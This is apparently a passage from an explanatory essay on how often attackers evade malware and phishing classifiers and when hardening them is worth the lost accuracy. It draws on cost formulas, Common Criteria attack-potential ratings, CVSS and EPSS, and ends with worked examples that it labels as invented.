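According to PromptRiskDB, the pages evaded the model that compares their appearance with that of real brands, but other parts of the system identified them. The sample therefore covers attackers the company was already catching.

Experts also can't always tell how an attacker chose a change. An attacker could blur a logo on a guess or after a thousand trials. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and the experts could recognise every optimised page, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. At that share, a sample of 100 would contain no optimised pages about 5% of the time.

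User reports fill only part of the gap. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues found that people who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at detecting phishing, probably because they were overconfident. A bank's regular customers may therefore be poor at noticing a fake version of its site.

A team can estimate how many evasive files it has missed by comparing two separate sources. Suppose investigators find 50 files that evaded the classifier last year, and a later scan with newer tools finds 80, including 20 of the 50. The scan found 40% of the investigators' files. If it also found 40% of all the evasive files, there were about 200 in total, and the team has seen only 110 of them. But the best-disguised files are likely to escape both sources, so the real total is probably higher.

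### Observations from 2025 and 2026

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided one of these gaps by starting from phishing sites that security companies, banks and others had reported, so their collection could include pages that a detector would confidently get wrong. They used about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 to test seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with known brands. Some detectors did much worse than they had on the selected data in earlier papers.

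The researchers then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages exploited the detector's sequence of steps, for example by leaving out the login form it checked for. Others had logos or layouts that the model represented much like harmless ones. Many of the remaining changes were simple, such as recolouring or removing a logo. Phishers were probably not targeting these research models, so some failures may have been ordinary model errors rather than deliberate evasion.

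Ji and colleagues also altered logos in their own tests. Simple changes and white-box attacks both seriously weakened logo-based detectors, and the white-box changes carried over between models. Optimised attacks would therefore have worked, but a phisher has little reason to use an optimised attack when deleting a logo gets the same result.

Even this large collection may lack the rarest attacks. The researchers' software could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million reported addresses. To remove errors, they then kept only groups of similar pages with more than 20 screenshots. Those groups covered over 90% of what they had collected, but a page built to deceive one person would be among the most likely to be missing.

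The most recent observation comes from Barracuda, an email security company. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text to get past filters, including filters that use AI. The attackers used language models to work on this scale. The count comes from a vendor with products to sell and covers only the emails it recognised. A team would also need the total number of emails scanned to turn the count into a rate.

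This method resembles the one that worked on Cylance. It doesn't require the model's parameters, but hardening could still help against it, since a monotone filter like the one described earlier would resist added text. Defenders therefore have reason to harden classifiers against the simple methods that attackers use.

### How much access attackers have in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, studied what attackers could access rather than what they had done. They asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry who could see or change their data and who could use their models. They compared the answers with what researchers assume about six kinds of attack, including evasion and model stealing.

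All six attacks were possible in at least some of the systems, but researchers often assumed attackers had more access than they would in practice. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not use it at all. Studies of black-box evasion and model stealing also assumed more queries than real systems would allow. Grosse and colleagues add that some attacks need few queries, so query limits don't remove the danger.

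The survey supports the critics' view that typical attackers know less than a white-box attacker. It is weaker evidence about security classifiers, because the respondents worked on many kinds of AI and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online groups. An antivirus company also differs from many of the businesses in such a survey, because anyone can buy its model and study it. Grosse and colleagues considered mainly public access, and warn that the real exposure may be larger.

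### How much accuracy hardening is worth

Raff and colleagues offer a way to turn the dispute into a calculation. Their model compares the expected cost of an ordinary classifier with that of a hardened one. It uses five quantities:

- $A$ is the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy.
- $z$ is the accuracy that hardening takes away.
- $p$ is the share of all inputs that attackers have altered to evade the classifier. Malware that nobody has altered in this way doesn't count towards $p$.
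- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- $c_a$ is the cost of an error on an attack.

The model assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, so the expected cost per input is

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p .$$

It assumes that the hardened classifier is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. Its expected cost is

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a p(1-A+z).$$

Hardening breaks even when the two costs are equal. Removing the terms that appear on both sides leaves

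$$c_a p(A-z)=c_n(1-p)z .$$

The left side is the saving from attacks that no longer succeed, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors. If $r=c_a/c_n$ is the number of times more an attack costs than an ordinary error, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting is

$$z=\frac{prA}{(1-p)+pr}.$$

(The simplified equation printed in the paper leaves out a factor of $z$, so it doesn't give this result.)

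Raff and colleagues give an example in which the classifier is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error count equally. The hardened classifier has to be at least 94.05% accurate to break even, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points. At that minimum, it would make 9,405 more ordinary errors per million inputs and stop 9,405 attacks.

The answer depends heavily on $r$. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the team can give up 8.7 points. If it costs a hundred times as much, they can give up 47.7 points, which would leave the classifier wrong more often than right. No security product could operate like that, so at this extreme the formula mainly shows how far a high cost per attack can outweigh a low attack rate.

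These figures leave out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. In their example with equal costs, hardening that lost half a point of accuracy would prevent a net 4,500 errors per million inputs, which would be worth at most $4,500 if each error cost $1. A large mail provider could filter enough messages to recover a training bill that a small company could not.

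Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, largely because they judge white-box evasion to be so rare for the average company that $p$ is close to zero. They make an exception for products like Cylance's, which customers can take apart, and call robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies for such products.

### Attacks that the hardening doesn't address

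The model assumes that hardening works equally well against every attack, whereas the Windows tests described earlier showed that training against one method may do nothing about another. Raff and colleagues don't include this possibility, but the model needs only one more quantity to cover it. Let $q$ be the share of attacks that the hardening addresses, and suppose the rest succeed as before. The break-even condition becomes

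$$c_a p q(A-z)=c_n(1-p)z,$$

which gives the earlier formula with $rq$ in place of $r$:

$$z=\frac{prqA}{(1-p)+prq}.$$

The table shows the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when $A$ is 95% and $p$ is 1%.

| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | Hardening addresses all attacks | 10% of attacks | 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
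| 10 times | 8.7 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 100 times | 47.7 | 8.7 | 0.95 |

If attacks do ten times as much harm as ordinary errors but the hardening addresses only a tenth of them, the acceptable loss falls from 8.7 points to 0.95. Hardening can therefore leave a team worse off, even when attacks are very harmful, if most attackers use a method that it doesn't cover.

The critics would have to show that $q$ is small. Evidence that few attackers use gradients isn't enough, because hardening developed with a white-box attack may also stop some simpler attacks. The team has to measure this effect on attacks it has recorded.

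### Where the calculation can mislead

Accuracy counts false alarms and missed malware together, although they rarely do equal harm. Suppose a mail service receives a million attachments a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that let everything through would be 99.9% accurate. The team should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

Suppose that each day the hardened filter stops 50 more altered files than before, but raises 500 more false alarms and misses five more ordinary malicious files. If every malicious file that gets through costs $1,000 and every false alarm costs $20, hardening saves $50,000 a day and costs $15,000. If a false alarm costs $100, the daily cost rises to $55,000 and hardening no longer pays. The loss of accuracy on unaltered files is the same in both cases.

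The attack share is also hard to measure. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully labelling a random sample of inputs to put an upper limit on $p$, but a small sample leaves a wide range. If a team checks 1,000 inputs and finds no attacks, $p$ could still be as high as about 0.3%. If an attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error and the hardening addresses every attack, the acceptable accuracy loss could then be anything from zero to about 22 points. To lower that maximum to one point, the team would have to check about 28,000 inputs and find no attacks. These limits hold only if the people checking can recognise an attack.

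The values of $p$ and $q$ also change, because attackers respond to what the defender does. Suppose a million inputs include 9,000 attacks that use simple tricks and 1,000 that use optimised changes, and an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. Hardening against the optimised changes is then worth at most 0.95 points of accuracy. Now suppose the team finds an easy way to block the simple tricks. If half of the attackers who used them give up and the other half switch to optimised changes, 5,500 attacks remain, all of them optimised, and the same hardening is worth about five points.

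If the team hardens the classifier first, the attackers behind the 1,000 optimised attacks can switch to simple tricks that still work. If they do, the hardening brings no benefit, even though its value under the formula was 0.95 points. This is a good reason to deal with the simple methods first, but not to ignore the optimised ones indefinitely. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to become the easiest method eventually if a company improves only its other security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Attackers' growing skill could make this shift happen sooner.

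### Rare attacks and large losses

Advocates of worst-case hardening can argue that even if most attacks are simple, the rare sophisticated ones may cause most of the damage. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that some errors can do orders of magnitude more damage than others. If a bank's model approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money or a court may recover it, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

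Suppose a company faces 1,000 attacks in a year. In 990 of them, attackers use simple tricks, and each success costs the company $1,000. In the other ten, a skilled group uses an optimised evasion, and each success costs $1 million. Those ten attacks are 1% of the total but account for 91% of the money at risk ($10 million of $10.99 million).

Setting $q$ to the share of attacks that the hardening addresses would badly undervalue protection against the ten attacks. The average attack costs about $11,000, so if an ordinary error costs $1,000, $r$ is about 11. With $q$ at 1%, $rq$ is only 0.11, and the acceptable accuracy loss is about 0.1 points when attacks make up 1% of inputs. But the attacks that the hardening would stop cost 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error. Using 1,000 for $r$ raises $rq$ to 10 and the acceptable loss to 8.7 points. When costs vary this much, $q$ should be the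 share of attack losses that the hardening addresses, not the share of attacks.

The reply is arithmetically sound, but it needs evidence that optimised evasions cause the large losses. In one case that Raff and colleagues review, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations of people) to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues list this as a black-box attack, and think that the office could have prevented much of the loss with fingerprints, in-person registration or cryptographic keys. Large losses can therefore come from attacks that white-box hardening doesn't address.

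Raff and colleagues consider robustness a priority for governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. These organisations have more to lose from a single successful attack, and some face attackers who can afford to try several methods at once. Hardening the classifier protects them against such an attacker only if the other methods are also difficult.

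## Choosing the test and the spending for a particular system

People who certify secure products, or who decide which software flaws to fix first, face much the same problem as a team with a classifier. They need to know what a well-informed attacker could do, but they don't have the resources to treat every possible attack as imminent. Both groups have established ways to assess what an attacker could do separately from how likely the attack is.

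### Rating the effort an attack requires

Common Criteria is an international standard for judging the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Its manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), explains how to rate an attack by the effort it requires, or attack potential.

At the lowest level of testing, evaluators only search public sources for known weaknesses. At higher levels they study the developer's design documents, and at the top two levels they work through all the design evidence according to a plan. At those levels they know far more about the product than most attackers do, but they score any attack they find by what an attacker would need to find it and carry it out.

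| What the attacker needs | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for a day or less | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for none | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for information that only a few people hold |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for a month or more, or at least 100 samples |
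| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of specially made equipment |

An attack that totals up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer chooses which level the product should withstand, and the product fails if any attack at or below that level succeeds. In the manual's example, a product claimed to withstand High attacks fails because an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

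Under this points system, an attack on a classifier scores higher if it needs inside knowledge. Suppose an expert needs two months to work out how to evade an antivirus model that anyone can install. The attack scores 7 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 13 rates as Enhanced-Basic. If it also required parameters that only a few employees could access, it would score another 11 points and rate as High. However, evaluators have to consider lower-scoring ways of reaching the same result. An expert could instead spend the two months training substitute models, which requires no inside knowledge. That might add 4 points for extra computing power and 1 for brief access to the real system, making 18 in total, or Moderate. If someone then published the evasion as a tool that anyone could run in a day, the score could fall to 0.

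The points don't measure how likely an attack is. Common Criteria says that an attacker's high motivation may suggest an attack is imminent, but that it is hard to derive a probability from motivation except at the extremes. Developers consider likelihood earlier, in a risk assessment outside the standard, when they choose the level of attack the product should withstand. A product can pass with a known weakness if exploiting it would take more effort than that level allows.

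According to the manual, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Common Criteria (2025) has published corrections to the 2022 documents, so a team using the points should check the current text.

### Scoring severity and likelihood separately

People who manage software flaws use two scores. One is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS, 2023) from FIRST, a non-profit that supports teams who respond to security incidents. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and tells analysts to assume that the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability" and also knows the target's general configuration and default defences.

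Analysts don't assume that this well-informed attacker knows secrets specific to the target, such as an encryption key. If an attack requires such a secret, they record it as more complex, which can lower the score. FIRST defines a secret as information that no amount of reconnaissance could reveal. The parameters of a model on customers' computers clearly don't meet that definition.

Vendors usually publish the Base score, which describes a reasonable worst case. Unless someone adds information about real threats, the calculation assumes that attackers have a working exploit (a means of using the flaw), even though FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* puts the share of published flaws with known exploits at only 3% to 5%. Customers can also adjust the score for their own defences. In one of the guide's examples, a score of 9.3 falls to 8.7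 behind a firewall and to 7.7 with an intrusion prevention system as well. FIRST asks people to label each score with the kinds of information used, so that nobody mistakes a Base score for one that accounts for threats and local defences.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as a machine-learning estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. When two flaws are equally severe, a team might therefore start with the one attackers are more likely to exploit.

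Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* shows how much effort an organisation can waste by choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone. The company compared scores for about 239,000 published flaws with the exploitation it recorded over the following 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more would have meant fixing about 121,000 flaws (50.7%). This would have covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws, but only about 6% of the fixes would have been for exploited flaws. With EPSS, an organisation could have covered roughly the same share of exploited flaws by fixing about 14,000 flaws (6%), and 47% of those fixes would have been for exploited flaws.

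Empirical Security's staff helped create EPSS and the company sells services based on it, so these figures come from an interested party. They also date from March 2025. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* claims a 23% improvement for the version due in June 2026.

The figures also depend on which flaws count as exploited. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) found that 0.5% of fixes chosen using CVSS and 4.9% of those chosen using EPSS dealt with an exploited flaw. It compares these with earlier research, where the figures were 3.9% for CVSS and 45.5% for EPSS. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists 1,513 flaws as exploited, while the security company VulnCheck lists 4,599. Empirical Security reports that around 12,000 are exploited every month. But in all these comparisons, EPSS was roughly eight to twelve times better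 than CVSS at picking out exploited flaws.

The other fixes were not entirely wasted, because attackers may use some of those flaws later. *FORGE* (2026) also cites research which found that EPSS likelihood scores were often low or missing when severe flaws entered CISA's list. There is little history from which to predict a new kind of attack, so organisations still need to know how much damage it could do.

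### Where the comparison with classifiers fails

A team can separate the two questions in the same way, but it cannot reuse the scores, because EPSS is trained on thousands of exploited flaws and nobody has a comparable record of attacks on classifiers. Biggio and colleagues thought it impossible to predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier would face. A team can still estimate a range, but it should not present that estimate as if it had as much data behind it as an EPSS score.

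The pass rule in Common Criteria doesn't suit classifiers either. One successful attack fails a product, and some malicious file will probably get past any classifier even without much effort. The team therefore needs to know how many files get through at each level of effort. Hardening a classifier may also reduce its ordinary detection, whereas a patch can remove a software flaw without making the program worse at its job.

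Changing a secret also does less for a classifier than for a cryptographic system. Common Criteria treats an attack as impossible in practice if it takes two weeks and the key changes every week. Retraining a classifier every week doesn't give the same assurance, because inputs that evaded the old model often evade the new one too.

Finally, an evasion is easy to copy. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure devices, contrasts smartcards with connected devices and calls the scaling of attacks on the latter "catastrophic". An evasion of a popular antivirus product is closer to an attack on connected devices, because one person can find it and thousands can use it. Under Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), smartcard evaluators give one set of points for finding an attack and another for repeating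 it, then add them together. For a classifier, keeping the two scores separate would be more useful, because the difficulty of finding an evasion offers little protection once someone has shared it.

The three systems below and all their figures are invented. They illustrate how a team might choose its test and spending after completing its inventory of what attackers can learn.

### An antivirus model on customers' computers

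A company sells an antivirus product that keeps its model on the customer's computer. Anyone can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like, so the company tests against a white-box attacker. Its testers follow the procedure described earlier, allowing large additions as well as small ones. They also try simple tricks from past incidents, which some customers will face even if nobody extracts the model.

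Testers should attack the complete product as well as the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes tests, carried out with full access, of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. When one component failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it received data they were not designed for. Improving each model separately would not have fixed these errors.

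Suppose the company's testers get 700 of 1,000 malicious files past the product, mostly by adding harmless data that the program never uses. The company considers two remedies. An input check would remove unused data before the model scores the file, while adversarial training would change the model itself. The testers adapt their attack to each version, with these results:

| Version | Altered files that get through, out of 1,000 |
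|---|---|
| Current product | 700 |
| With the input check | 300 |
| With adversarial training | 250 |
| With both | 220 |

Adversarial training looks better when the company compares it with the current product than when it compares it with the product after the input check is added. Suppose training also makes the model miss one more in every hundred ordinary malicious files, and the input check has no such effect. If every missed file does the same harm, adversarial training by itself reduces total harm when more than about 2% of malicious files arrive with alterations as good as the testers' own. Once the input check is in place, training stops only another 80 of every thousand altered files, so it reduces total harm only when that share exceeds about 11%.

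The company should therefore add the input check first, provided it doesn't cause problems for harmless installers, which often carry extra data. It should then pay for adversarial training if it sees altered files often enough, or if the files that would get through do much more harm than ordinary malware. The case for adversarial training is stronger if customers are slow to install updates.

### A cloud mail filter

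A mail provider runs a filter built from a public model on its own servers. The filter shows no scores, but anyone can open an account and see whether a file arrives. The provider tests against a grey-box attacker who has the public model and can submit files. It also runs a white-box test on each major version to find weaknesses and to learn what would happen if someone stole the model.

The number of submissions matters more here than the number of bytes changed. Suppose the grey-box attacker gets 28% of files through with up to ten submissions per file, and 52% with up to 1,000. The provider could block an account after ten rejected files, so an attacker who wanted 1,000 attempts would need roughly 100 accounts. If accounts cost ten cents each, that adds $10 to the cost of the attack and will deter few people. Requiring a phone number for each account would add $500 if each number costs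 the attacker $5.

Evtimov and colleagues found some support for this approach. In their tests, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. They suggest that after several bad inputs, a system should stop processing inputs and revealing its answers. They draw on the older principle of work factor, that a defence should take much more resources to overcome than to provide. Blocking accounts will help less against an attacker who has a copy of the complete filter.

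Faster retraining would have to come out of the same budget. To decide whether to fund it, the provider can time how long its testers take to adapt an old evasion, as described earlier. If they adapt it faster than the provider can respond, the provider would do better to spend the money on noticing evasions sooner.

Hardening is worthwhile if attackers still succeed too often within the ten submissions the provider allows. Before paying for it, the provider should test the hardened model on past attacks and use the break-even formula from the previous section to decide how much accuracy to give up for the protection.

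### A detector inside one network

A manufacturing company has trained its own detector for suspicious traffic inside its network. The detector sends alerts to a small security team but doesn't block anything, and outsiders can't see whether it has noticed them. The main test should therefore use a black-box attacker who gets no feedback. The testers make simple changes to the timing and size of malicious traffic, and try evasions built using a substitute detector they trained on public traffic data.

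They also test against an attacker who has already taken over an employee's computer and can read the alerts. A white-box test may still help them find features that are too easy to fake, but not forecast attacks.

False alarms may cost this company more than the training does. Suppose the detector examines ten million connections a day and raises false alarms on 0.001% of them, or 100 a day. If hardening doubles that rate and each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the security team has nearly 17 more hours of work a day. The company could instead spend those hours investigating alerts that it now ignores, or collecting records from the computers themselves, so that evading the network detector would not be enough to hide an attack. Restricting who can read the alerts and copy the model would cost even less.

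The company could harden the model against simple changes that the testers found effective, if doing so adds few false alarms. To justify hardening against a white-box attacker, it would need evidence that an attacker could get the model, or that one undetected intrusion could cause an exceptionally large loss. If it has neither, it can record the weakness as a known risk, much as a product can pass a Common Criteria evaluation with a weakness that only attackers above its chosen level could exploit. It should also record what would make it reconsider, such as letting the detector block connections automatically.

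### Reporting the results

A report on any of these systems should show how the result changes with the attacker's knowledge and with the amount of change and effort allowed. It should show likelihood separately. This example continues the invented mail filter, with the percentage of malicious files that get through:

| What the attacker uses | Up to 1 KB added | Up to 1 MB added | Work to find the method, then repeat it | Attacks identified last year | Estimate for next year |
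|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tricks from past attacks | 3% | 9% | Hours, then minutes | 20,000 | 15,000–40,000 |
| The public model, without submissions | 12% | 25% | Weeks, then a day | 0 | 0–500 |
| The public model and 10 submissions per file | 16% | 28% | Weeks, then a day | 2 | 0–500 |
| The public model and 1,000 submissions per file | 30% | 52% | Weeks, then days | 3 | 0–200 |
| A complete copy of the filter | 61% | 88% | Months, then hours | 0 | 0–50 |

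Alongside the table, the report should give the version and threshold tested, the false-alarm rate, the detection rate for unaltered malware, and any files the testers excluded. It should explain where the estimates came from and who made them, and warn that the count of identified attacks may be too low.

The last column changes how a manager would read the others. If attackers can add up to 1 MB to a file, simple tricks would get at least 1,350 files through next year (9% of 15,000), while attackers with a complete copy of the filter would get at most 44 through (88% of 50). Each of those 44 files would have to cost about 31 times as much as a file that got through with simple tricks for the two kinds of attack to do equal damage. That is possible if the well-informed attackers choose valuable targets, so the manager should ask for evidence on costs before deciding.

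Reporting a worst-case result as a single headline figure is one sign of misuse. "Malware evades our filter 88% of the time" and "our filter stops 97% of evasions" would both be false descriptions of this table, although both percentages appear in it or follow from it. Each figure should keep a label that includes the attacker's knowledge and the limits on the attack, just as FIRST asks people to label CVSS scores.

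Another sign is a request for money with no estimate of how likely the attack is. If the team has too little evidence to give even a range, it can say so and report how common the attack would have to be to change the decision. In the antivirus example, the company only needs to know whether the share of malware that arrives altered is likely to be above or below 11%.

Readers should also be wary of a report that doesn't compare the simulated attacks with recorded ones. Suppose the mail provider's testers spent three months adding data to programs, while most of the malware that reached customers came in password-protected archives that the filter couldn't open. The white-box result might be accurate, but hardening the model wouldn't stop those archives.
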